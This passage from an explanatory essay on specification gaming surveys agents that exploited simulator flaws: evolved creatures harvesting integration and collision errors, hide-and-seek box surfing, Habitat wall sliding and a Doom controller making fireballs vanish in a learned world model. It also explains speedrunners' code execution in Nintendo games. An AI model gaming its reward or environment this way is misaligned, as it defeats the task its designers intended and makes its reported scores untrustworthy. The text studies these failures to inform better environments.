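This case matters more than the others for the question of what a fixed action space limits. The agents in Minecraft and NetHack got rewards they hadn't earned, and the StarCraft agents got help inside the battle. Here, a permitted tic-tac-toe move shut down a separate program. Under the intended rules $T_{\text{int}}$, the move only adds a mark to the board, but it also affected a computer's memory, which is not part of the game's state. This behavior could evolve without the network having any information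 about that memory, because networks that made distant moves won more often.

However, this case doesn't apply directly to an agent with a short list of buttons. The tic-tac-toe program did damage through the size of a number it could choose freely, whereas an Atari agent can't choose a number above 17. An agent with so few inputs would have to build up a harmful state over many steps. The tic-tac-toe program could also stop its opponents but not make them run instructions of its choice.

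## Errors in physics engines and learned simulators

A physics engine only approximates real motion, so its results are slightly wrong even when its code has no bugs. It advances in time steps, often a few thousandths or hundredths of a second long, and makes a simplifying assumption about how bodies move within each step. The error in a single step is usually too small to notice, but an agent can repeat a movement thousands of times. If the errors add up to extra speed or height, training will favour the movements that accumulate them fastest.

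### How a time step creates energy

The simplest way to step a simulation forward is the *explicit Euler method*, which holds each body's velocity and acceleration constant for the length of a step. A weight on a frictionless spring is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its resting position, $v$ its velocity, and $\omega$ the rate at which the spring makes it oscillate. The spring accelerates the weight by $-\omega^2 x$, so one step of length $h$ gives

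$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

Per kilogram of weight, the system has the energy $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, which never changes in a real frictionless spring. Putting the new position and velocity into the same formula gives

$$E_{n+1} = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n$$

The multiplier is above 1 for any step length, so the simulated weight gains energy at every step. With $\omega = 10$ per second and $h = 0.01$ seconds, it gains 1 percent per step. After 100 steps, which is one simulated second and about one and a half swings, it has $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times its starting energy.

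If you plot $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion follows a circle, and a bigger circle means more energy. An Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always lands outside the circle, where the energy is higher.

The energy gain rises steeply with the rate of oscillation. Over the same second, a spring with $\omega = 5$ gains 28 percent, while one with $\omega = 20$ ends up with about 50 times its original energy. Shortening the step to $h = 0.001$ cuts the first spring's gain to about 2.5 percent but takes ten times as much computation. If the engine instead updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the weight, the energy fluctuates but does not keep growing, provided $\omega h$ stays below 2.

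### Bodies that overlap

Time steps can also cause an engine to miss collisions. A body moving at 50 metres per second travels 1 metre in a step of 0.02 seconds. If the engine checks for collisions only at the end of each step, the body can pass through a wall 0.5 metres thick, because it may be 0.3 metres in front of the wall at the end of one step and 0.2 metres behind it at the end of the next.

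A very small body gets through the wall from half of all starting distances, so an agent that can adjust its run-up can get through every time. Making the body more than half a metre long prevents this, because it then overlaps the wall at some step wherever it starts.

Once the engine finds two bodies overlapping, it has to separate them. Real solid objects don't overlap, so mechanics supplies no law for this and the programmer has to make one up. One common rule treats the overlap as a compressed spring and pushes the bodies apart with a force $F = kd$, where $d$ is the depth of the overlap and $k$ a chosen stiffness. In a gradual collision this works well, because a body loses as much energy on the way in as it gets back on the way out. But a long step can carry the body to depth $d$ before the force has acted at all. The body has then lost nothing, and the engine still pushes it out with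 the energy

$$E_{\text{free}} = \tfrac{1}{2} k d^2$$

Suppose a 1-kilogram body reaches the ground at 1 metre per second just as a 0.02-second step begins. It sinks 2 centimetres during the step without slowing. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the overlap stores 2 joules, four times the body's kinetic energy of 0.5 joules. If the engine computed the rest of the bounce exactly, the body would leave the ground at about 2.2 metres per second, more than twice its arrival speed.

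### Evolved creatures and free energy

Simulated creatures have benefited from both kinds of error. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that converted sensor readings from the limbs into joint torques. His program varied the bodies and networks together and kept the creatures that moved best.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes two faults in Sims's simulator that his evolved creatures exploited. The simulator used the Euler method, which was accurate enough for ordinary movement. When Sims selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which built up integration errors and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring calculation explains why twitching produced this effect and slow strokes did not. When he selected for jumping, creatures knocked the corners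 of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into the overlap problem when they evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator used shorter time steps only for robots with more cells, on the assumption that these would be less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated in long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out again, and the energy this released made the robots vibrate quickly across the floor. The researchers responded by raising the minimum number of cells, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator set the step length.

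The numbers themselves can also fail. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier, and got almost perfect solutions suspiciously early. The programs applied an enormous force, too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value sometimes came out as zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the aircraft or its pilot. This resembles the program that crashed its opponents in five-in-a-row by choosing a huge coordinate, since both exploited the size of a number they controlled. (The collection's heading calls Feldt's case a floating-point overflow. Floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, whereas whole numbers wrap round, so the exact mechanism is unclear.)

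Models without time steps can also be exploited. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolutionary search produced one with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next result violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Strange behaviour in a simulator can come from a flawed score rather than bad physics. Before Sims's creatures learned to walk, he scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. The fault was in the score, since a real tower would fall over too. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless cites the towers as a case of AI exploiting a simulator's imperfections.

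Dharna and colleagues make a similar mistake when they count a simulated humanoid's behavior among exploits of bugs in the engine's code. Researchers had removed the rule that ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops too low. It fell down at once and pushed itself along with its hips, hardly touching the ground with its feet. Nothing in their account of this behavior breaks the laws of mechanics.

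Evolution could also redesign the bodies of Sims's and Cheney's creatures, whereas game-playing agents can't change theirs. The soft robots lengthened the simulator's time step by having fewer cells, which no sequence of joystick movements could do. Agents with fixed bodies and a fixed list of actions are therefore better evidence of what such a list prevents.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, with two ramps and three to nine boxes that they could move. An agent could push itself along the floor or turn, grab the nearest object, and lock an object in place, and it could do all three at once. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

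Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward. After that, the hiders gained 1 point per step if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

The two teams trained against each other, so each new strategy made the other side's old one less useful. Baker and colleagues report this order, with approximate running totals of games played:

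| Strategy | Team | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into forts by ramp | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the play area | Hiders | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later, no figure given |

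(They also give 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, for reaching the fourth strategy. The lower figure may mark its first appearance and the higher one the point at which it was established.)

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek environment, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride, or "surf", it to the hiders' fort. The researchers had expected the locked ramps to keep the seekers out. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted the forts but not the surfing, and OpenAI writes of strategies "we did not know our environment supported."

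Box surfing worked because the researchers' move action applied a force to the agent even when it was off the ground, without requiring it to push against anything, and the grab action tied the agent to the nearest object. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, grab it and move, taking the box along. A person standing on a box cannot do this because the box pushes back as hard as the person pushes it, so the two go nowhere without something else to push against.

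Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues attribute it to "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", which fits better because MuJoCo correctly computed the motion that the environment's code specified, and shorter time steps would have made no difference. The intended rule $T_{\text{int}}$ for the move action was something like walking, but the implemented rule $T_{\text{imp}}$ was a push that worked anywhere.

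The hiders learned to counter surfing without any repair to the simulator. They locked all the boxes during the preparation phase, although teams of one or two often ran out of time and the hiders' reward kept falling. Surfing was also harder to discover than its simplicity suggests. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, training produced at most four of the six strategies, so surfing never appeared, even though the move action was unchanged.

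#### Ramps pushed through walls

One of the hiders' tricks did involve an error in how the engine handled contact. According to OpenAI, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall and the seekers could not reach it. The intended rules allowed hiders only to move a ramp away and lock it, but the error let them remove it from the game.

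Neither account explains how the ramp got through. The hiders were surely not moving it fast enough to skip the wall in a single step, so it is more likely that steady pushing forced the ramp to overlap two walls at once, and the engine's corrections for one wall interfered with its corrections for the other. A ramp that sinks far enough into a wall may also be closer to the outside than the inside, and an engine that separates bodies by the shortest route would then push it out on the wrong side. These explanations are conjecture, and there are no figures for how often the trick succeeded.

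#### Running away for ever

An earlier version of the game had an endless floor. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and that they always won. Baker and colleagues mention the same behaviour but say that the hiders carried boxes. Some of the boxes were long and flat-sided, so the two accounts probably describe the same objects.

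The researchers put walls round the play area and added a penalty of 10 points for any agent that went too far outside a square 18 metres across. The endless floor had been a gap in the environment's design, not a physics error. Adding walls may have made the ramp trick worthwhile, because objects on the far side of a wall are out of reach. In later tests with one agent on each side and no walls, hiders again fled behind boxes.

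### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Simulator errors harmed only the game in hide-and-seek. They matter more when engineers train a robot in simulation, because the robot then has to work in a real building where those errors don't exist. Kadian and colleagues measured how one such error affected results in Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to navigate 3D scans of real homes and offices.

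Their agents had only four actions: turn left by 30 degrees, turn right by 30 degrees, go forward by 25 centimetres, and stop. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. A second score also took account of the route. For each trip it is

$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest possible route and $p$ the length of the route the agent took.

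When an agent walked into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface instead of stopping it. Its programmers chose this rule deliberately, and many video games use it because it makes movement smoother for human players. Habitat measured the distance covered in each step as a straight line from start to finish, which passed through the wall if the agent had slid around a corner. Agents learned to cut corners by walking into them. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

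To see how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues set up a room with cardboard obstacles, scanned it, and ran nine trained agents in the room and in its virtual copy. Each agent attempted five trips three times in each of three layouts, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in simulation. They then calculated the correlation between the agents' scores in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 would mean that the agents rank in much the same order in both, and a value near 0 would mean that simulation scores don't help predict real ones.

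Under the settings of a public 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success on the robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then tried other settings for the virtual tests, turning sliding on or off and adding different amounts of random error to the agents' movements. The best combination, with sliding off and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The competition's settings also had no random error, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

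The result is striking, but it is based on only nine agents. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same robot runs on which they report the improvement, which tends to inflate the reported figure. This probably matters little here, because the choice was effectively whether to turn one setting on or off, and that setting's effect has an obvious physical explanation.

Their claim that agents which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world" has less support. Three of the nine agents had trained with sliding on. On the robot, these three averaged an SPL of 0.61, against 0.55 for the six that had trained with it off. The comparison isn't clean, because the six had also trained with random movement errors, and a single room with a few boxes may have few places where sliding would shorten the path. In a much larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off lowered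 the average SPL of the three from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the six only from 0.63 to 0.46. So the three did depend more on sliding, but they did not fail disastrously on the robot.

A low correlation can result from ordinary differences between the simulated and real set-ups, without any agent exploiting the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) applies the same measure to robot hands and arms that had learned from real demonstrations. A standard set of simulated tasks gave a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, while simulations built to match the real conditions gave 0.895.

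Six years after Kadian and colleagues identified the problem, Habitat still lets agents slide unless researchers change the setting. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examines the published code for several navigation methods and finds that all but one switch sliding off. The exception, FGPrompt, keeps the default, and a test run of its code confirmed that its agents are trained and tested with sliding on. Its scores are therefore hard to compare with the others'.

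### Agents that exploit a learned simulator

Researchers can train a neural network to simulate a game instead of programming the simulator by hand. The network learns from recorded play to predict the next moment from the current one and the player's action. An agent can then practise inside this network, called a *world model*, as if it were the game. The implemented rules $T_{\text{imp}}$ are whatever the network predicts, and the intended rules $T_{\text{int}}$ are those of the original game. Since both exist as running programs, researchers can measure the gap between them by letting the same agent play in each.

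Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *World Models* (2018) with a scene from the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

Their system had three parts, which they trained in this order:

1. An agent moved at random through 10,000 games while the computer recorded the screen.
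2. A first network learned to compress each screen image into a list of 64 numbers, $z$.
3. A second network, M, learned to predict the next $z$ and whether the player would die, given the current $z$, the player's action and M's own memory of earlier steps, $h$.
4. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, learned to choose actions from $z$ and $h$. It trained by an evolution strategy, entirely inside the game that M generated.

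In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that, in some runs, the monsters in the learned model's version of the game never fired. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. A player cannot do this in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the controller could exploit the learned simulator, M. First, M had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and a controller in training will move towards those situations if it survives longer there. Second, the controller received M's hidden state, $h$, which they compare to seeing a game engine's whole internal memory and not just the screen.

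The comparison is inexact because the controller could read $h$ but not write to it directly. It could change $h$ only by choosing ordinary movements, which M used as input when updating its memory. Training still found movements that put the memory into a state after which no fireball appeared.

#### Adding randomness

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the generated game less predictable. M does not predict a single next moment. It assigns probabilities to several different kinds of outcome, such as a monster firing or holding its fire, and the computer draws one of them at random. A setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, changes these probabilities before the draw:

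$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay as M predicted them. Lower temperatures make likely outcomes even more likely, while higher ones make rare outcomes more likely. If M gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing, a temperature of 0.5 reduces this to 1.2 percent and a temperature of 0.1 to almost zero, while a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 13 percent. Higher temperatures also increase the random variation within each kind of outcome, so a fireball's path becomes harder to predict.

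Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the variation between games:

| Temperature | Score in the generated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
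| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random movement | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Previous best on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers got almost perfect scores in the generated game but did no better than random movement in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the generated one it had trained in, and beat the previous best score by a wide margin.

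Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at the lowest temperature, 0.1, the monsters never fire whatever the player does, because M can no longer get from an outcome without fireballs to one with them. The controller therefore has nothing to exploit or learn, so this is not really a case of cheating. At 1.0 the monsters do fire, and the controller still scored higher in the generated game than in the real one, as one would expect if it still benefited from M's errors. But the table reports survival, not how often fireballs vanished, so the higher score could also come from other differences between the two games.

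Randomness makes the simulated game dangerous again and disrupts tricks that need precision. To make fireballs vanish, a controller has to steer M's memory into a particular state. If each step adds an unpredictable change, the same movements lead to a different state each time, and the trick works too rarely to be worth learning. Dodging a fireball still works under most of these changes. Sticky actions similarly disrupt an agent that has memorised a sequence of inputs. A controller that can survive the noisier game also finds the real one easier, because fireballs fly predictably there.

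Too much randomness is also harmful. At a temperature of 1.30, the generated game sometimes killed the player for no visible reason, and the controller barely reached the 750 steps needed to solve the task, though its results varied much less. The best temperature had to be found by testing controllers in the real game, because choosing by scores in the generated game would have selected the worst ones. The remedy therefore reduced the amount of real play needed for training but still required testing in the real game.

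#### Correcting the model

Ha and Schmidhuber also discuss methods that address the model's errors more directly. They write that estimating the uncertainty of each prediction, as some earlier systems did, helps but does not fully solve the problem. Other systems used a learned model only for the first part of training and finished in the real environment, where a trick that depends on the model stops earning reward.

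A single round of training was enough in the *Doom* experiment, but for harder tasks *World Models* proposes repeating the process. The controller trains in the generated game and then plays the real one, and M learns from the new recordings before the controller trains again. If the controller has learned to put out fireballs, it will try this in the real game and get hit, which gives M examples of the situations it got wrong. Each round may leave other errors for the next controller to find, as Punch's physicists discovered with carbon, but the new data comes from the controller's own play instead of random play.

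Dharna and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers increasingly replace hand-written environments with learned ones and treat them as real, so that the model's blind spots become "new laws of physics for the agent to exploit." Their example is still the 2018 case. Larger models trained on more varied recordings should make fewer mistakes than M did, but Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation does not depend on the size of the network. A model learns from a limited set of recordings, and an agent trained inside it is rewarded for reaching situations those recordings don't cover whenever the model's mistakes there are in the agent's favour.

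## How ordinary play can corrupt memory and redirect the processor

Ha and Schmidhuber's controller changed its simulator's hidden memory using only the normal movements of *Doom*. Speedrunners change the working memory of real consoles in the same way. In a few games, they have also made the processor leave the game's program and run instructions they had encoded in button presses and the positions of shells and enemies.

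### Bytes, addresses and jumps

A console's memory is a row of numbered cells. Each cell holds one *byte*, a whole number from 0 to 255, and the cell's number is its *address*. Programmers usually write both in base 16, whose digits are 0 to 9 and then A to F, and put 0x in front. So 0x15 is 1 × 16 + 5, or 21, and 0xFF is 255. An address above 255 takes more than one byte, and Nintendo's early consoles store the lowest byte first, so the address 0x4218 appears in memory as 18 42.

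A byte does not indicate whether it is data or an instruction. The byte 4C can be a position 76 pixels from the left edge of the screen, but if the processor fetches it as an instruction, it means "jump to the address in the next two bytes". The *program counter* holds the address of the next instruction, and the processor runs whatever it finds there. Many modern computers mark parts of memory as data and stop a program that tries to run them, but the consoles discussed here do not.

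Most of the time the program counter moves through the game's own code, which players can't change. But some jumps depend on values in working memory:

- A *jump table* is a list of the addresses of routines. The program works out a number, called the index, reads that entry in the list and jumps to the address it finds. If the table starts at address $B$ and each entry takes $n$ bytes, entry $i$ is at $B + ni$, and nothing in this sum stops $i$ from being too large. With 20 entries numbered 0 to 19, an index of 21 makes the program read bytes beyond the table and jump to whatever address they happen to form.
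- The *stack* is an area of working memory where the program notes the place to resume after it finishes a subroutine. If something overwrites that note, the processor resumes somewhere else.

A programmer could test every index before using it. But the test takes time and cartridge space, and in a game that works as intended the index is never out of range.

### Three requirements

In Digital Trends' *How Zelda*, the speedrunner dannyb says that arbitrary code execution always needs two things: control over a region of memory, so that the data there can mimic code, and a way to make the game run code from that region. The redirection itself takes two steps, because no button writes to the program counter directly. An exploit of this kind therefore needs:

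1. a *corrupted value*, which the player's inputs put into memory,
2. a *route to the program counter*, by which the program uses that value to decide what to run next,
3. *controlled bytes* at the destination, which the player has arranged to form instructions.

*Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, by a player called -7, lists three possible routes to arbitrary code execution on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES): the wrong section of the cartridge's code, an unintended jump to a stored address, and a damaged stack. It says the hard part is finding a bug that provides one of these routes, because a bug can look dramatic and break the game without letting anyone run code. For example, the blinking level in *Q\*bert* gives nearly a million points, but nobody has shown that it affects the program counter.

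### Super Mario World

*Super Mario World* (1990) is a platform game for the Super Nintendo (SNES) in which Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur who swallows things and spits them out. The game stores Mario's power-up state at address 0x19, as 0 for small, 1 for big, 2 for the cape and 3 for fire. *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE*, a set of instructions for speedrunners, shows how to raise this number above 3 and what happens as a result. Its addresses apply to the American cartridge that combines the game with *Super Mario All-Stars*.

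#### Raising the power-up state

The player does the following in an early level, Yoshi's Island 3:

1. Throw a shell at a block that contains a Yoshi egg, from a spot where this makes a copy of the block. Two Yoshis hatch, one of them invisible. The game normally allows only one at a time but, according to TASVideos, a website for tool-assisted speedruns, it skips that check when two eggs appear together.
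2. Let the visible Yoshi take a shell into his mouth, then drop him into a pit. The other Yoshi becomes visible and now holds a *null sprite*. His mouth is empty, but the game records its contents as object number 255.
3. Park this Yoshi on one exact pixel near a swinging platform and make him spit. The power-up state goes up by 1.

The game has only 12 slots for moving objects, or *sprites*, numbered 0 to 11. According to a 2011 TASVideos post about an earlier glitch in the same level, the game writes an object's horizontal position to address 0xE4 plus its slot number when Yoshi spits it out. For slot 255, that address is 0xE4 + 0xFF = 0x1E3, which is on the stack.

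In the run that the post analyses, Yoshi stood at position 0x86 and spat to his left, so the object appeared 16 pixels away at 0x76. The game wrote 76 over half of a return address. The return instruction adds 1 to the stored address, so the processor resumed at 0xEE77. The power-up glitch probably relies on the same stray write, but with a return address that leads to an instruction that adds 1 to the value at 0x19.

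The player has about nine frames (0.15 seconds) to spit, and missing that window will probably crash the game. Mario starts with fire (state 3), so doing this twice raises his state to 5.

#### Looking up a routine that does not exist

When Mario collects a power-up, the game uses a jump table to find the routine to run. *All Five Games (SMAS+SMW) ACE* reports that if Mario is in state 5, collecting a 1-up mushroom, which normally gives an extra life, makes the game read outside the table. In state 21, either a 1-up or an ordinary mushroom has this effect.

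The document doesn't give the formula for the index, but a simple one fits these cases. Suppose the five power-ups have numbers $k$ from 0 for the mushroom to 4 for the 1-up, and Mario's state is $p$. Then

$$i = 4k \lor p$$

where $\lor$ combines two numbers in binary, with a 1 wherever either of them has a 1. For the four valid states this is the same as $4k + p$, so the index runs from 0 to 19. A 1-up in state 5 combines 10000 with 00101 to give 10101, which is 21. A mushroom in state 5 gives only 5, a valid entry, which would explain why the route starts with a 1-up. In state 21 both items give 21.

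The bytes beyond the table form the address 0x3103D0, which on this console refers to the same location as 0x03D0 in working memory. The processor jumps there and is no longer running the game's own code.

#### From picture data to the controllers

The game keeps a list at 0x03D0 of the small pictures it is about to draw. Each entry takes four bytes, which store the picture's horizontal position, vertical position, number, and properties such as colour. A player who moves things around the screen therefore changes bytes that the processor will run.

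*Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013) describes a neat use of this in a run that reached the same list through a different glitch. Masterjun put a P-switch, a button that Mario can carry, at horizontal position 4C and vertical position 18. Part of its picture is number 42. The processor read 4C 18 42 as the instruction "jump to 0x4218", the address where the console stores the buttons currently held on the controllers.

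The route that starts from the power-up table gets to 0x4218 less directly:

| Address | Normal contents | What the player does beforehand | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x03D0 | Yoshi's picture | Parks Yoshi on an exact pixel | The processor runs harmless instructions up to 0x03D8 |
| 0x03D8 | Leftover picture of a shell | Leaves the level with the shell at position 4C | 4C F0 8C: jump to 0x8CF0 |
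| 0x8CF0 | The game's code, entered halfway through an instruction | – | The code happens to call 0x02F0 |
| 0x02F0 | Picture of a white splat | Throws a shell upward at the right spot | 10 F0 7C 20 18: jump to the address stored at 0x1829 |
| 0x1829 | Vertical speeds of bits of eggshell | Scrolls the screen so that one bit vanishes early | The stored address is 18 42, or 0x4218 |
| 0x4218 | Buttons held on the controllers | Holds buttons on four controllers | Call 0x00E4 |
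| 0x00E4 | Horizontal positions of sprites | Spits shells at chosen pixels | The processor runs the player's instructions |

Much of this is luck. In the jump to 0x8CF0, the player chose only the 4C. The F0 is the vertical position the game gives unused pictures to keep them off the screen, and the 8C is the shell's picture number. These two bytes happen to form the address of useful code.

At 0x4218 each controller supplies two bytes, with one binary digit for each button. Adapters called multitaps let the player connect four controllers, and clamps hold down the buttons on the extra ones:

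- L and R on the first controller give 30 00.
- A, X and L on another give E0 00.
- L, B, Y, select and down give 20 E4.
- Y and select give 00 60.

The first four bytes have no important effect. The sequence 20 E4 00 calls the routine at 0x00E4, and 60 returns from the call that led here.

Three shells that Yoshi spat out have left the bytes 84 19 60 at 0x00E4. The first two bytes mean "store the number in register Y at 0x19". Register Y still contains 21 from the table lookup, so this three-byte program sets Mario's power-up state to 21. GamesBeat's *Watch someone use glitches to inject Flappy Bird into Super Mario World* describes him as at a 21st power-up level that the game doesn't have. From then on, an ordinary mushroom sets off the chain, and the player can repeat the process with new instructions, for example to start the end credits.

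There is another way to exploit the table. In *Submission #4315*, Masterjun (2014) had Yoshi eat a Chuck, an enemy that the game wrongly lists as a power-up. Yoshi's tongue normally passes through Chucks, so nobody would notice the mistake in ordinary play. Masterjun emptied the sprite slot on Yoshi's tongue just as a Chuck was about to occupy it. The table lookup then sent the processor to an address with no memory behind it. There the processor ran whatever byte was last on the console's data lines, and it eventually reached the controller data.

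### Super Mario Bros. 3

The exploit in *Super Mario Bros. 3*, for the NES, starts with a pipe bug that Lord_Tom and Tompa (2014) describe in *Submission #4288*. If the player presses down while the game is pushing Mario out of the right side of a pipe's end, he enters the pipe as if he were standing in the middle. In level 7-1 this takes him outside the level, where he touches an invisible, glitched block.

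Touching the block makes the game write to address 0x9C70, which lies outside the level's data and belongs to the cartridge. The write can't change the cartridge's stored code, but the cartridge holds more code than the processor can address at once, and a write there switches which section the processor can access. The processor continues at the same address in the wrong section, where the instructions eventually overflow the stack and lead it into working memory at 0x0081.

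The controlled bytes are the horizontal positions of three enemies, which the game stores one after another just beyond that address. They have to be 32, 225 and 143, or 20 E1 8F in base 16, which means "call the routine at 0x8FE1". That routine plays the scene in which Mario rescues the princess. (The middle number can also be 227.)

A piranha plant provides the 32, and two koopa shells provide the other numbers. Mario can carry only one shell at a time, so he has to throw both. He must time the throws so that both shells and the plant are in the right positions on the single frame when he enters the pipe. The enemies must also be in the right memory slots, which depends on the order in which they appeared on screen.

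### Stale references in Ocarina of Time

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998) runs on the Nintendo 64, which copies much of a game's code from the cartridge into working memory. A stray write can therefore alter the code itself.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Overview* describes the glitch, called *stale reference manipulation*. The game keeps a record in memory for each object, and when the hero, Link, picks up a rock, the game stores the address of the rock's record. While Link holds the rock, the game writes the position of his hands and the direction he is facing into that record. Under some conditions, the game removes the rock from memory but keeps the address. Something else then loads into the same space, and the game goes on writing Link's position and direction into it. Programmers call this kind of error a *use-after-free* bug.

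A tool-assisted run on TASVideos uses it to reach the credits. Link first walks back and forth between two areas several times, which shifts the objects in memory into the right places. He then picks up a rock. The camera ends up so far away that the game stops updating and drawing the rock, and when Link carries it into the other area, the game removes it from memory. By the time he comes back, the right code has loaded where the rock used to be in memory. He drops the rock while facing one of 44 adjacent directions out of 65,536, a range of about a quarter of a degree. The game writes that direction over part of an instruction in the code for a hidden object that rewards him for jumping across platforms, and the altered instruction lets the run redirect the program counter.

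The instruction now sends the processor to Link's record. Two adjacent angles there, one for the direction he last moved and the other for the direction he last aimed, form the bytes 08 04 75 E4. The angles are roughly 11 and 166 degrees, but the processor reads their bytes as an instruction to jump to 0x8011D790, where the game keeps the latest controller inputs.

In October 2019, a player called Glitches0and0stuff noticed that an object held by Link's boomerang could turn into a door. Two weeks later he was using the effect to change what was in treasure chests, and two weeks after that players first used the exploit to run code. Someone had noticed similar behaviour as early as 2007, but players then lacked the tools to examine the game's memory closely.

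### The crash in The Lost Levels

On 13 March 2025, a casual player called LuigiSidekick posted a clip of *Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels* crashing in its last level, 8-4. The game was released in Japan in 1986 as *Super Mario Bros. 2*. LuigiSidekick had not been looking for an exploit, and GamesRadar's *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* quotes the player asking, "How the hell did I do that?" On 28 March, Simplistic6502, who knew the speedrunning scene, reproduced the crash in an emulator and saw that it might be exploitable.

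alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025), in *Submission #9613*, explain the cause. The game has six slots for enemies and similar objects, and marks an empty slot with a 0. A long bar of fire needs an extra slot, so the game searches for a 0. If all six slots are full, the search runs past the end of the list and finds a 0 in a byte that nothing uses. Loading a second long firebar makes it search further, into the list of enemy types, where 0 stands for a green Koopa Troopa. The game overwrites that 0, and the Koopa becomes an enemy of type 0x84, which doesn't exist.

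The game uses that corrupted type number to choose the routine that moves the enemy, which sends the processor to 0x0747, in working memory. The first byte there is a timer that changes when Mario takes damage, and bytes a little further on record the buttons held on the two controllers. If the inputs and timing are right, the processor reads 6C 8D 00, which means "jump to the address stored at 0x8D". The bytes at 0x8D and 0x8E are the positions of two of Mario's fireballs, and when they hold 81 and AA, they point to the routine that starts the ending.

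The player supplies one instruction and one address, and the game's own code handles everything else. *Mario's Next ACE*, a newsletter article from The Gold Split, puts the time saved at 17 seconds, which is a lot in a game that the best players finish in under eight minutes.

A programming error of this kind is useless if players have no way to trigger it. The original *Super Mario Bros.* has the same faulty search, but alexyweb and colleagues say that none of its levels lets the glitched enemy appear. FinalBoss' *Super Mario Bros just got its "holy grail" glitch* reported in April 2026 that players had nevertheless achieved code execution in the original, though only in the version for the Famicom Disk System, Nintendo's floppy-disk drive. FinalBoss is a minor site, but its report is consistent with -7's most promising lead, which was also in the disk version.

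### What a person can do by hand

At first, only tool-assisted runs could achieve code execution in *Super Mario World*. The first credits glitch had about a one in a billion chance of happening, according to a guess in the 2011 TASVideos post. It needed two particular values from the game's random number generator. The people who made these runs got those values by making fish bounce, since each bounce advances the generator three steps. Masterjun's 2013 run worked on a real console, but he said an earlier run by the glitch's discoverer had relied on an emulator bug.

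A player called Jeffw356 then found a simpler method, and he too performed it first on an emulator. Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) reports that SethBling used it by hand on an original SNES and reached the credits in 5 minutes 59.6 seconds.

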